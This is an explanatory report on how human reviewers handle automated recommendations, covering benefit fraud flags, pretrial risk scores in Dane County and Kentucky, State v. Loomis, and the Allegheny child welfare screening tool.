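# Human review of automated decisions: whether reviewers judge the case or explain the result

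## What a human reviewer is asked to do

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines what a computer system proposes to do about someone, usually before the proposal takes effect. Judges see a risk score before they set bail, and benefit caseworkers see a fraud flag before they stop a payment. Loan officers, insurance doctors and child welfare workers use similar tools. Some systems are short checklists with fixed weights, and others are statistical models fitted to many past cases. In this report, the recommendation is the score, flag or proposed decision, and the reviewer is the person with formal authority to accept or change it. Governments and companies usually defend the arrangement by saying that the system brings consistency, while the person catches its mistakes and notices what is unusual about a case.

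Scholars disagree about how well human review works. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in the Fordham Law Review, argue that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a survey of research on risk scores in criminal courts, find no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. Both claims could be true, because "review" covers several jobs, and people can do some well and others badly.

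### One file, two reviewers

In a hypothetical case, a woman claims housing benefit as the only adult in her household. A fraud-detection system compares her claim with the agency's records and gives it a score of 0.87, which appears on the caseworker's screen as "likely fraud: stop payment". The screen also lists the factors that raised the score most: the address register shows a second adult in the flat, her bank account received two large deposits, and she has moved three times in two years. Her file also contains a scanned letter, which the system does not process. In it, her landlord writes that her brother stayed with her over the winter and left in March.

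A caseworker called Marta reads the letter and rings the landlord. She asks the claimant for the tenancy agreement and the source of the deposits. The deposits turn out to be an insurance payout in two parts, and the register is out of date, so Marta lets the payments continue. If the landlord had told her that the brother still lived there, she would have stopped them.

Her colleague Owen reviews the same file, but he starts from the flag and looks for evidence to support it. He thinks that three moves in two years look evasive, that the deposits are large, and that a friend could have written the letter. He stops the payments and writes a paragraph citing all three. He would have stopped them even if the claimant had never moved, and would only have left out the sentence about the moves.

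Marta exercised individual judgement, because she reached her decision by weighing the facts of this case and would have decided differently if the relevant facts had been different. Owen did not, even if his paragraph is longer than hers. The list below the flag is an explanation, meaning an account, given by or about the system, of why it produced its recommendation. An explanation can be accurate about the score without establishing whether the claimant lives alone. Marta and Owen write their reasons in the file, meaning the grounds a reviewer states for a decision. Owen's reasons are also a rationalisation, because he wrote them to support a result he had already taken from the flag.

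A reviewer can rationalise in good faith, and Owen may sincerely believe that he checked the claim. Rationalising can also lead to the right result. If the claimant had been hiding a partner, Owen would have been right to stop the payments, but he still would not have judged her case. Marta could have judged the case and still got it wrong, if the landlord had lied to her. She could also have agreed with the system, since a reviewer can judge each case individually and still accept every recommendation in a pile if the facts support each one.

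This makes the two files hard to audit later, because both contain relevant facts and a decision that seems to follow from them. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg on why institutions require officials to give reasons. Institutions do so because people are inscrutable and prone to error, and they don't expect officials to describe their own thinking accurately. Stated reasons give the claimant something to contest, but they are weak evidence of how the reviewer reached the result.

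Owen's treatment of the letter is an example of automation bias, which means following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Another fault is selective adherence, which means following a recommendation only when it fits what the reviewer already believes. Suppose that Petra, who works in the same office, believes that people who move a lot are usually hiding something and that pensioners are usually honest. She signs the flags on frequent movers and clears the flagged pensioners without checking either. Petra produces plenty of overrides, which are decisions that depart from the recommendation, so a manager who worries only about rubber-stamping would think well of her. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also mention distrust, alongside automation bias, as a way for the pairing of person and system to fail. A reviewer who ignores every recommendation gets no benefit from the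 good ones.

### When the review happens

Marta's agency shows its reviewers only the claims the system has flagged. Other institutions organise review differently, and the choice determines which mistakes a reviewer can catch.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its automated system flags 500 claims, and 150 of those are fraudulent. If a person reviews every case before the decision, as a judge does at a bail hearing, she could clear the 350 honest claimants the system flagged and catch the 50 frauds it missed. But she has to read 10,000 files, which in most agencies leaves a few minutes for each.

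Reviewing only flagged cases reduces the caseload to 500. Reviewers then never see the 50 missed frauds, and every file they open is already marked as suspected fraud. They also rarely see ordinary unflagged claims, so they have little basis for judging how many honest tenants move three times in two years.

In a third arrangement, the agency acts on the flag at once, and a person looks at the case only after a complaint. If a fifth of the 350 honest claimants complain, 70 reach a reviewer and 280 lose money without anyone reading their file. Complainants can supply facts that the records lack, but to correct an error the reviewer has to undo a decision her own agency has already made. Complainants are also unlikely to be a random sample of the people the system got wrong, because those who did not understand the agency's letter or did not know they could object will not complain.

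### What a reviewer can add to a prediction

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi provide a simple notation for what the system and the reviewer each contribute to a case. Y is the outcome to be predicted, which in their field is whether a defendant will be rearrested, be convicted again or miss a court date. The system uses recorded characteristics X, such as age, charges and criminal history, to make a prediction f(X), where f is whatever formula turns the records into a score.

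A judge also predicts Y. She sees X and case-specific information U, which consists of relevant facts missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples). Noise, written ε, also affects her prediction. It includes fatigue and striking cues, such as a defendant's demeanour, that carry little or no information about Y. Her prediction is therefore g(X, U, ε).

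In the benefit file, X contains the register entry, the deposits and the moves. U contains the landlord's letter and whatever he tells Marta on the phone. The claimant's irritable tone would probably count as ε, and so would the fact that Owen uncovered a real fraud the day before. U and ε are harder for a reviewer to separate in practice than on paper. Remorse and demeanour are almost the same observation, and each belongs under U only if it helps to predict anything. A reviewer may therefore feel that she has noticed something important about a person when it is only noise.

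Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not draw this conclusion, but their set-up implies that review can improve decisions only if the reviewer knows something that the system does not, makes better use of the same records, or pursues aims that the prediction leaves out. If none of these conditions holds, only noise can move her to depart from the recommendation, and her departures will on average do harm as long as the system is right more often than not.

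People usually hope that a human reviewer will know something the automated system does not. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a caregiver paid by the state. It included a field for foot problems, and an assessor who visited one applicant recorded none because the applicant was an amputee. The entry was true in a sense, and anyone who had met the applicant would have known how to interpret it. Solove and Matsumi argue more generally that automated decisions rely on quantifiable data and neglect qualitative data, to the point where the decision itself becomes a different one. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied judges working without a score. They sampled bail decisions that no simple formula could reproduce and traced every one to a data error, a charge from outside the county or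 a detail missing from the structured data. This shows that judges respond to such facts, but not that they respond well.

A reviewer who has only the same records as the formula has less room to improve on it. A formula applies the same weights every time, whereas Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list inconsistency in handling both X and U among the characteristic weaknesses of human judges. But some formulas are crude. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial score, uses nine factors, and its designers appear to have rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. A person who understands what a record means can sometimes do better than a formula that only counts it. For example, the register may give a surname and date of birth which suggest that the second adult is a brother, but a formula that only counts adults at an address doesn't use those details.

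The decision also depends on aims, because a score of 0.87 only forecasts fraud. Whether to stop the payment depends on how bad it is to cut off an honest tenant compared with paying a dishonest one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that choosing the threshold for acting on a score is a normative matter. Marta might believe the 0.87 and still ask for documents first, because the claimant has small children and the rent is due on Friday. She would be overriding the recommendation without disputing the prediction. Researchers usually see the decision but not the reasoning behind it, so they cannot easily tell whether a judge who releases a high-risk defendant doubted the score or was weighing something else, such as what punishment the offence deserves. The literature calls this the omitted payoff problem.

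Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also insist on separating how well a system predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and what happens when people receive its output as advice. A system can outperform judges and still fail to improve their decisions when it advises them. So an agency with an accurate system and competent staff cannot assume that the two together decide well. It has to look at their joint decisions, and the figure it is most likely to have is the override rate.

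### Why counting overrides is not enough

Suppose a system issues 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A recommendation is wrong here if it is mistaken given everything the decision is supposed to take into account, not just if a forecast failed. Two reviewers each go through all 1,000 and override 50.

For example, two reviewers might each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and override 50. The first reviewer picks her overrides at random, so she can expect to correct 5 errors and create 45, leaving 140. The second is better at spotting errors. He replaces 45 wrong recommendations with right decisions, which we call corrective overrides, and spoils 5 right ones, leaving 60 errors.

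| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors made | Errors remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Overrides with discernment | 50 | 45 | 5 | 60 |

Both active reviewers have an override rate of 5 percent. If W recommendations are wrong and a reviewer makes k overrides, of which c are corrective, then W + k − 2c errors remain. With 100 wrong recommendations and 50 overrides, the number of remaining errors ranges from 50, if every override is corrective, to 150, if none is. Review reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the overrides are corrective. A reviewer who signs everything leaves fewer errors than one who overrides at random, so a healthy override rate does not prove that an agency's staff are thinking.

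A low override rate also proves little about whether a reviewer judges each case. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 1 percent of them, and someone who saw only that rate could think she was approving recommendations without checking them.

The two active reviewers differ in which recommendations they override. The discerning one overrides 45 percent of the wrong recommendations and about 0.6 percent of the right ones (5 of 900). The random one overrides 5 percent of each. A first test of whether reviewers are judging is therefore whether the decision changes when the recommendation is wrong. Petra, with her views on pensioners, would do badly on this test unless her prejudices happened to match the system's mistakes.

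The test is often hard to apply because somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong. If Owen stops a payment and the claimant gives up, nobody finds out whether she was honest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same difficulty in bail research, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if a judge had released him. They call this the selective label problem. The test works best where researchers planted the errors or where someone later established the truth independently.

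A second test, which follows from the definition of individual judgement, is whether the decision responds to case-specific information. For example, two files have identical records and flags, but the landlord writes in one that the brother has left and in the other that he is still there. Marta decides the two files differently, while Owen decides them the same way. The test does not require anyone to know the true answer in every case. It does require the added fact to be relevant, because a reviewer swayed by an irritable phone manner is also responding to something the system cannot see. A reviewer can pass one test and fail the other. One who never opens an attachment might correct a crude formula by reading the records more intelligently, but she would still miss anything outside the database.

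### Whether people are owed individual judgement

Many people think human review matters for more than reducing errors. They think someone whose benefits or liberty depend on a decision is entitled to have a person judge her case, even if a formula would be right just as often. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that European data protection law has embraced such a right and American law is moving in the same direction, but no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

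In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) traces many objections to automated decisions to an idea of individual justice, which holds that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea, since even a very accurate system would still be generalising from past cases.

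In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, Chiao (2023) traces the appeal of such arguments to the intuition that showing something is true of many people just like you is very different from showing that it is true of you. He does not think this intuition is decisive. In a standard example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no evidence distinguishes the one who held back. Jones was one of the prisoners in the yard. The probability that he took part is 0.99, but many philosophers hold that a court should not convict him on that basis. They would accept the word of an eyewitness who saw Jones hit the guard, even though eyewitnesses may well be less than 99 percent reliable.

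The benefit claimant is in a similar position. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021) explains that a risk score measures how often an outcome occurred among other people with similar recorded features, even after the data have been cleaned and bias removed.

The main objection comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whose book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* defends decisions based on generalisations. According to *Generalizing Disability*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, he argues that classifying people is inevitable and can be desirable. His objection is strongest when applied to supposedly individual evidence. We believe an eyewitness, for example, because people in general are fairly good at recognising and remembering faces. Chiao extends this argument to bail. A judge who orders detention after looking at an arrestee's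 job history and drug use is relying on generalisations about unemployed people and drug users, just as a risk score does, but nobody has validated the judge's generalisations.

Marta also generalised from earlier cases when she believed the landlord. She assumed that landlords usually know who lives in their flats and seldom lie for a tenant. Liu and Liang (2020) give an everyday example in *What it means to respect individuality*, where they set out the objection in order to answer it. Hearing one person call another "sweetie" is evidence that they are a couple only because the people who talk like that are mostly couples. If individual justice requires a decision that doesn't generalise from earlier cases, no human reviewer has ever delivered it.

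A better reply gives up that requirement and looks at how easily the evidence could be overturned. Jorgensen suggests that it is plausibly reckless to harm someone deliberately unless one's confidence is both high and resilient, meaning that little if any further information would bring it below the level needed to act. The worse the harm, the more resilient the confidence has to be. A score of 0.87 from three databases is fairly high and not at all resilient, since one phone call may be enough to demolish it. Had Marta made her calls and found the brother at home, her confidence would still have rested on generalisations, but it would have been much harder to upset. This seems to me^

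 the sounder footing for individual judgement, because it accepts Schauer's premise. A reviewer may generalise as much as anyone else, provided that she looks for the facts that could overturn the recommendation and lets them count.

Jorgensen's own account of the right to be treated as an individual goes further. She argues that criminal procedures must be justifiable to each person subject to them, and that people should come under extra suspicion only because of actions they are responsible for. Predictive factors must therefore be public and within people's control, and any unavoidable burden must be outweighed by benefits to those who bear it. She confines the argument to criminal law, but if it applied to benefits decisions, it would count against the flag itself. A tenant who moved three times because her leases ran out did not choose what raised her score, and she still faces the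 questions and the delay even when Marta reviews her case carefully.

Individual judgement can also conflict with consistency. Chiao treats the consistent application of law as an equally deep-rooted principle, and thinks accuracy always counts in a tool's favour, even when other values outweigh it. In the invented agency, whether the claimant can pay her rent depends on whether her file is assigned to Marta or Owen. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider such inconsistency a form of arbitrariness, because two people identical on every criterion can receive different decisions.

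Binns raises a related worry, that applying human judgement unevenly may itself produce inequities. Careful review takes time, so an agency that can do only a limited amount has to decide which claimants get it. If the agency reviews cases only after a complaint, most of the reviews will go to the people best able to complain.

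## Bail and sentencing: judges shown a risk score

People jailed after an arrest in the United States usually get a bail hearing automatically. A judge or a more junior court officer decides whether they can go home until trial, and in many counties the decision-maker now sees a risk score first. The hearings are short and numerous, so one might expect judges and officers to rubber-stamp the score often. These hearings are unusually well studied because one county in Wisconsin showed the score in half its cases and withheld it in the other half.

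### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dane County, which includes the city of Madison, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop it, and dozens of American jurisdictions have adopted it. The published list has nine inputs: age at arrest, a violent current charge, another charge pending at the time, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Race and gender are not inputs. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* also count nine in all. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, instead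 describe nine factors from criminal history and one demographic factor, age, which appears to make ten.

Each factor adds a whole number of points, and different factors count towards different scores. In the score for the risk of missing court, a pending charge, a prior conviction and a missed court date more than two years ago each add one point. A missed date in the past two years adds two points, or four if there was more than one. A fixed table converts the total, which runs from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. An arrestee with a pending charge, one recent missed date and no prior convictions has 3 points and a score of 4. A second score, also from 1 to 6, covers the risk of any new crime, and a yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of new violent crime.

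A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines these scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. Someone on a signature bond pays nothing up front, while someone on cash bail must leave a deposit with the court before release. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each county can set its own framework, so a judge can accept the forecast and still reject the county's policy. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, interviewed Dane County judge Nicholas McNamara, who did something like this when reviewing bail later in a case. He read the two six-point scores and the record behind them but paid little attention to the recommendation. He also largely ignored the violence flag because he did not know how the formula produced it.

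### The Dane County trial

Officers called commissioners hold the first hearings in Dane County. Greiner and his co-authors watched several sessions and found that each arrestee's hearing typically took three to seven minutes. The commissioner still had a good deal of information about the case. A police officer's sworn statement described the arrest, and a prosecutor and a public defender both spoke. The defender might mention the arrestee's job or family in the county.

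From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA in every eligible case. They printed the scores and the recommendation for the commissioner and the lawyers only if the case number ended in an even digit, so nobody at the other hearings saw them. Researchers could therefore count how often commissioners' decisions at those other hearings matched a recommendation they had not seen.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports these counts for 1,891 cases from the first year. The county's reports refer to "commissioners" in the plural, although the paper refers to "the judge", so the figures average over several reviewers, who may have behaved quite differently.

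| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, commissioner signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Commissioners agreed with the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when they could not see it and in 75.5 percent when they could. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 percent for the group that saw it, but the paper's own counts show that this figure belongs to the group that did not. Commissioners had a printout in 948 cases and agreed with the recommendation in 716 of them. At the lower rate, they would have agreed in about 662, so the printout accounts for a net gain of about 54 agreements, or roughly one in thirteen. More than 54 decisions may have changed, because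 seeing the recommendation could have led some commissioners to reject it and others to follow it. Still, most of the agreement would have occurred without the printout, so it was not deference.

Much of even the 70 percent agreement could be due to chance. Commissioners in the group without printouts chose signature bonds in about three quarters of cases, and the PSA recommended them in nearly two thirds. If the decisions and recommendations had been random in those proportions, they would still have matched about 57 percent of the time. So a high rate of agreement can mean little more than that commissioners usually choose release and the PSA usually recommends it.

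The printout did not change how many people had to pay, either, but it did change who had to. In each group, 705 arrestees got a signature bond. Commissioners do not seem to have rubber-stamped the recommendations they saw, since they overrode 48 percent of those for cash bail and 11 percent of those for a signature bond.

The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing in which the printout does seem to have decided the outcome. The arrestee had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them from a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence asked for a signature bond. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and said he would go along with the PSA, so the man got the signature bond. Asmus had heard both sides and openly used the recommendation to decide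 between them. A commissioner who was rationalising would have given another reason, such as the man's ties to the county.

### Whether the printout improved decisions

Ben-Michael and his co-authors count a decision as wrong if a commissioner demands cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Researchers can't observe the first error directly because of the selective label problem, but random assignment offers a way around it.

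Let q be the share of arrestees who would behave well on a signature bond. It should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Let s be the share who got a signature bond and did behave well, which researchers can count. The share who faced cash bail needlessly is then q − s. When researchers subtract one group from the other, q cancels:

needless bail (shown) − needless bail (withheld) = s (withheld) − s (shown)

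In the first version of the data, which Imai and colleagues published, 487 of the 943 arrestees in the group without printouts got a signature bond and never missed court, compared with 484 of 948 in the group with printouts. Needless cash bail was about 0.6 percentage points higher with the printout, and signature bonds followed by a missed court date were 0.2 points higher. The total error rate therefore rose by about 0.8 points, which is well within chance. Using an updated version of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash and cases where it recommended a signature bond, and found that seeing the recommendation had not made commissioners noticeably better at overriding the wrong ones.

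No arrestee in the trial had a bail decision made by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for how it would have performed. They found that if the county had followed the PSA every time, it would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the commissioners did. The PSA's overall error rate for new violent crime was also significantly higher. The researchers got similar results when they gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024.

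The commissioners deserve some credit for this, but perhaps not much. Only about 5 percent of the arrestees went on to a new violent crime, so an officer who gave everybody a signature bond would rarely have been wrong by that measure. When commissioners overrode the PSA, they mostly did so in favour of release, so they could have outperformed it through general leniency without being good at telling arrestees apart. The comparison also depends on how bad each type of error is considered to be. For missed court dates, the commissioners were clearly better only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. But the PSA alone was never clearly better at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

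Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, which covers the whole 30 months with two years of follow-up. The printout moved commissioners modestly towards its recommendations. Among arrestees with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the printout, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But arrestees with a printout and those without one did not differ significantly in missed court dates, new crimes, days in jail or racial fairness. At least one new offence was recorded for 28 percent of those with a printout and 27 percent of those without.

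Griffin and his co-authors tentatively offer two explanations. The PSA may have sorted people poorly, since the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from one score to the next. Bail itself may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrestees would behave well on one kind of bond and badly on another. If that estimate is right, even a perfectly careful commissioner could hardly have reduced crime by choosing bonds better. The error rates are therefore a better guide than the crime rate to whether commissioners judged well.

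The printout may also have helped by making the choice of commissioner matter less to whether an arrestee had to pay. In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied considerably less when commissioners had it. The county did not wait for the final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that clerks would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

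Studies without random assignment have reported better results for risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 such studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. The meta-analysis describes the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies were at serious risk of bias.

### Who benefits when judges override

Dane County's commissioners often overrode the risk score, and so did judges elsewhere. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Judges were more lenient towards young offenders than the tool suggested, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending.

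That looks like a mistake only if sentencing is meant solely to prevent crime. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they hold young people less responsible for what they do. A 19-year-old's age raises his risk score but gives the judge a reason to be lenient, so the score and the sentence will diverge even when the tool is accurate and the judge decides well.

Stevenson and Doleac also found, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences relative to the recommendation, a pattern that is harder to defend. The tool's influence declined over the years, though one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually letting the tool decide for them.

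A 2011 Kentucky law gave judges a stronger push to follow the risk score. It made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and required judges who wanted money bail to give a reason. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), by the economist Alex Albright, found that judges overrode the default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk level. Part of this gap arose because judges in different counties responded differently to the law, but Albright also found a gap within individual judges' decisions.

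Selective adherence would produce this pattern, because a judge who already thinks of Black defendants as dangerous will find a moderate score more believable for a white defendant. The judges may also have known relevant facts that were missing from Albright's data, and the override rate doesn't show how often that happened. But being free to override the score allowed judges to produce the disparity, even though they had to give a reason.

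Evaluating overrides requires comparing them with what defendants later did. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang attempted this for bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The court they studied assigned cases to judges at random, so they could compare judges who had seen similar mixes of defendants. In the 2023 working paper, they reported that about 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 90 percent did worse, and most of that group's overrides were no better than random ones.

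The authors then collected information that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless, had an out-of-state address or had committed the offence in aggravating circumstances. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this information improved a statistical model's predictions of the better judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which does little to predict whether someone will miss court or reoffend.

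Both groups of judges relied on facts beyond the score, but only one group's facts were good evidence. The study included only 62 judges, so its account of what the best ones did is tentative. Still, it is direct evidence that some reviewers can use case-specific information to correct a recommendation, and it suggests that most cannot.

### How judges decide without a score

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), gives reasons to doubt that judges who weigh everything about a defendant are common, though critics sometimes compare risk scores with such an idealised judge. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed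 extra people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released.

The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treating low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. In simulations, using the model could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

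Kleinberg and his co-authors also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model learns how judges usually respond to the facts on record and leaves out whatever varies from one hearing to the next. Since the model did better without that variation, much of what judges added in particular cases was probably noise.

These findings are compatible with those from Dane County. The New York model was complex and fitted to local records, whereas the PSA adds up points on nine factors. The New York gains were also simulated, so no judge had to decide whether to believe the model. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk, but whether a model should replace them in every case depended on how one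 weighed the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime.

Judges also seem to consider fewer facts than they claim. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton (2001), a rule that used only two factors best described how 75.5 percent of the participants decided bail. Dhami repeated the finding in 2003 with real decisions from two British courts. In an American study from 1975, long before such recommendations came from computers, Ebbesen and Konecni found that judges who said they weighed employment, local ties and criminal history relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

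But a rule that reproduces a judge's decisions may not be how she reached them. Suppose a judge would change her mind if she learned that a defendant had missed court because he was in hospital. If only one defendant in fifty has such an excuse, a two-factor rule will still fit nearly all her decisions, but it will miss the cases in which she exercised individual judgement.

Manchanda and colleagues studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted a decision tree to each magistrate's decisions, using at most five yes-or-no questions for each case about facts such as age and past warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree reproduced at least 85 percent of decisions.

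The authors had first removed about 18 percent of cases, though, because no good tree could predict them. A tree that gets 85 percent of the remainder right correctly predicts only about 70 percent of the original cases. Some of the excluded cases are useful evidence of individual judgement, because the magistrate plainly responded to facts missing from the data. In two of them, the defendants faced the same class of family assault charge and had similar records. The magistrate released one without cash bail and refused the other, explaining that the second defendant's assault was more severe.

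The trees also differed from one magistrate to the next. On similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision about 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. If a county introduces a risk score here, it will mostly be replacing 21 simple rules with one. The score risks displacing a closer look at the defendant only in unusual cases, and an agency could lose that benefit without much change in its averages.

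### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing also comes from Wisconsin. Police arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that the use of a score derived from other people's behaviour had violated his right to an individualised sentence.

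In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It accepted that he had such a right and that COMPAS describes groups of offenders. But it held that a judge may consider the score alongside other facts about the person. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not let it determine whether the offender can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must also state other factors that independently support the sentence.

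The court then required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings. They tell the judge that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot single out a high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
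- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it against Wisconsin's population;
- its makers designed it to help prison authorities with treatment, supervision and parole, rather than to help judges with sentences.

These warnings are sensible, but it is hard to see how a judge could act on them. She learns that the score may exaggerate a minority offender's risk, but not whether it does so for the man in front of her, or by how much. The warning about groups applies to every risk score, including those with published weights like the PSA, so it gives her no reason to trust one tool more than another. She could discount the score a little, ignore it, or read the warnings and carry on as before.

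The requirement for independent reasons demands more of her, but it is also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge later said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, but he had already seen the score and could not check what he would have done without it. Researchers in Dane County needed hundreds of hearings without a printout to estimate the printout's effect, and even then they could estimate only the average effect. A judge who starts from the score and searches the file for facts that agree with it, as Owen did with the fraud flag, can satisfy the court's requirement as easily as one who weighs the facts first.

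## Child welfare and college admissions: reviewers given wrong or arbitrary scores

The judge who sentenced Loomis could not prove that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Researchers can learn more about reviewers as a group when some scores are wrong or vary for reasons unrelated to the person being scored. A child welfare hotline in Pittsburgh displayed such scores by accident, and an American university did so on purpose.

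### The Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. According to the *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025), the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) receives about 15,000 calls of concern about children each year, many about a family need such as housing rather than abuse. Some callers are professionals who are legally required to report their suspicions, and others are members of the public. If the caller alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. The remaining calls mostly allege neglect, and the county decides whether to "screen in" each one, which means sending an investigator to the home.

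*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff in Allegheny County decide whether to investigate an allegation. A call screener takes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's databases, which hold earlier child welfare cases, criminal records and use of public services. She assesses how much danger the children are in and recommends whether to investigate. She runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county introduced in August 2016, only after making her recommendation. A supervisor reads her report alongside the score and makes the final decision.

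The first version of the tool contained two models. One predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years if it investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest of these scores. If any child's foster care score was 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still decide against an investigation, but had to document the reasons.

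### When the displayed score was wrong

For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) traces most of the errors to database queries that returned zeros instead of the actual entries, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. A smaller problem was that records change as a case develops. Staff may, for instance, name a different adult as the alleged perpetrator, so the score calculated later no longer matches the one on the screen.

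De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were equal or very close to the correct ones, but they do not report how many were wrong.

| Referrals | Share screened in |
| --- | --- |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | around 30% |
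| "Mandatory" label displayed, all | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label displayed by mistake | 57% |

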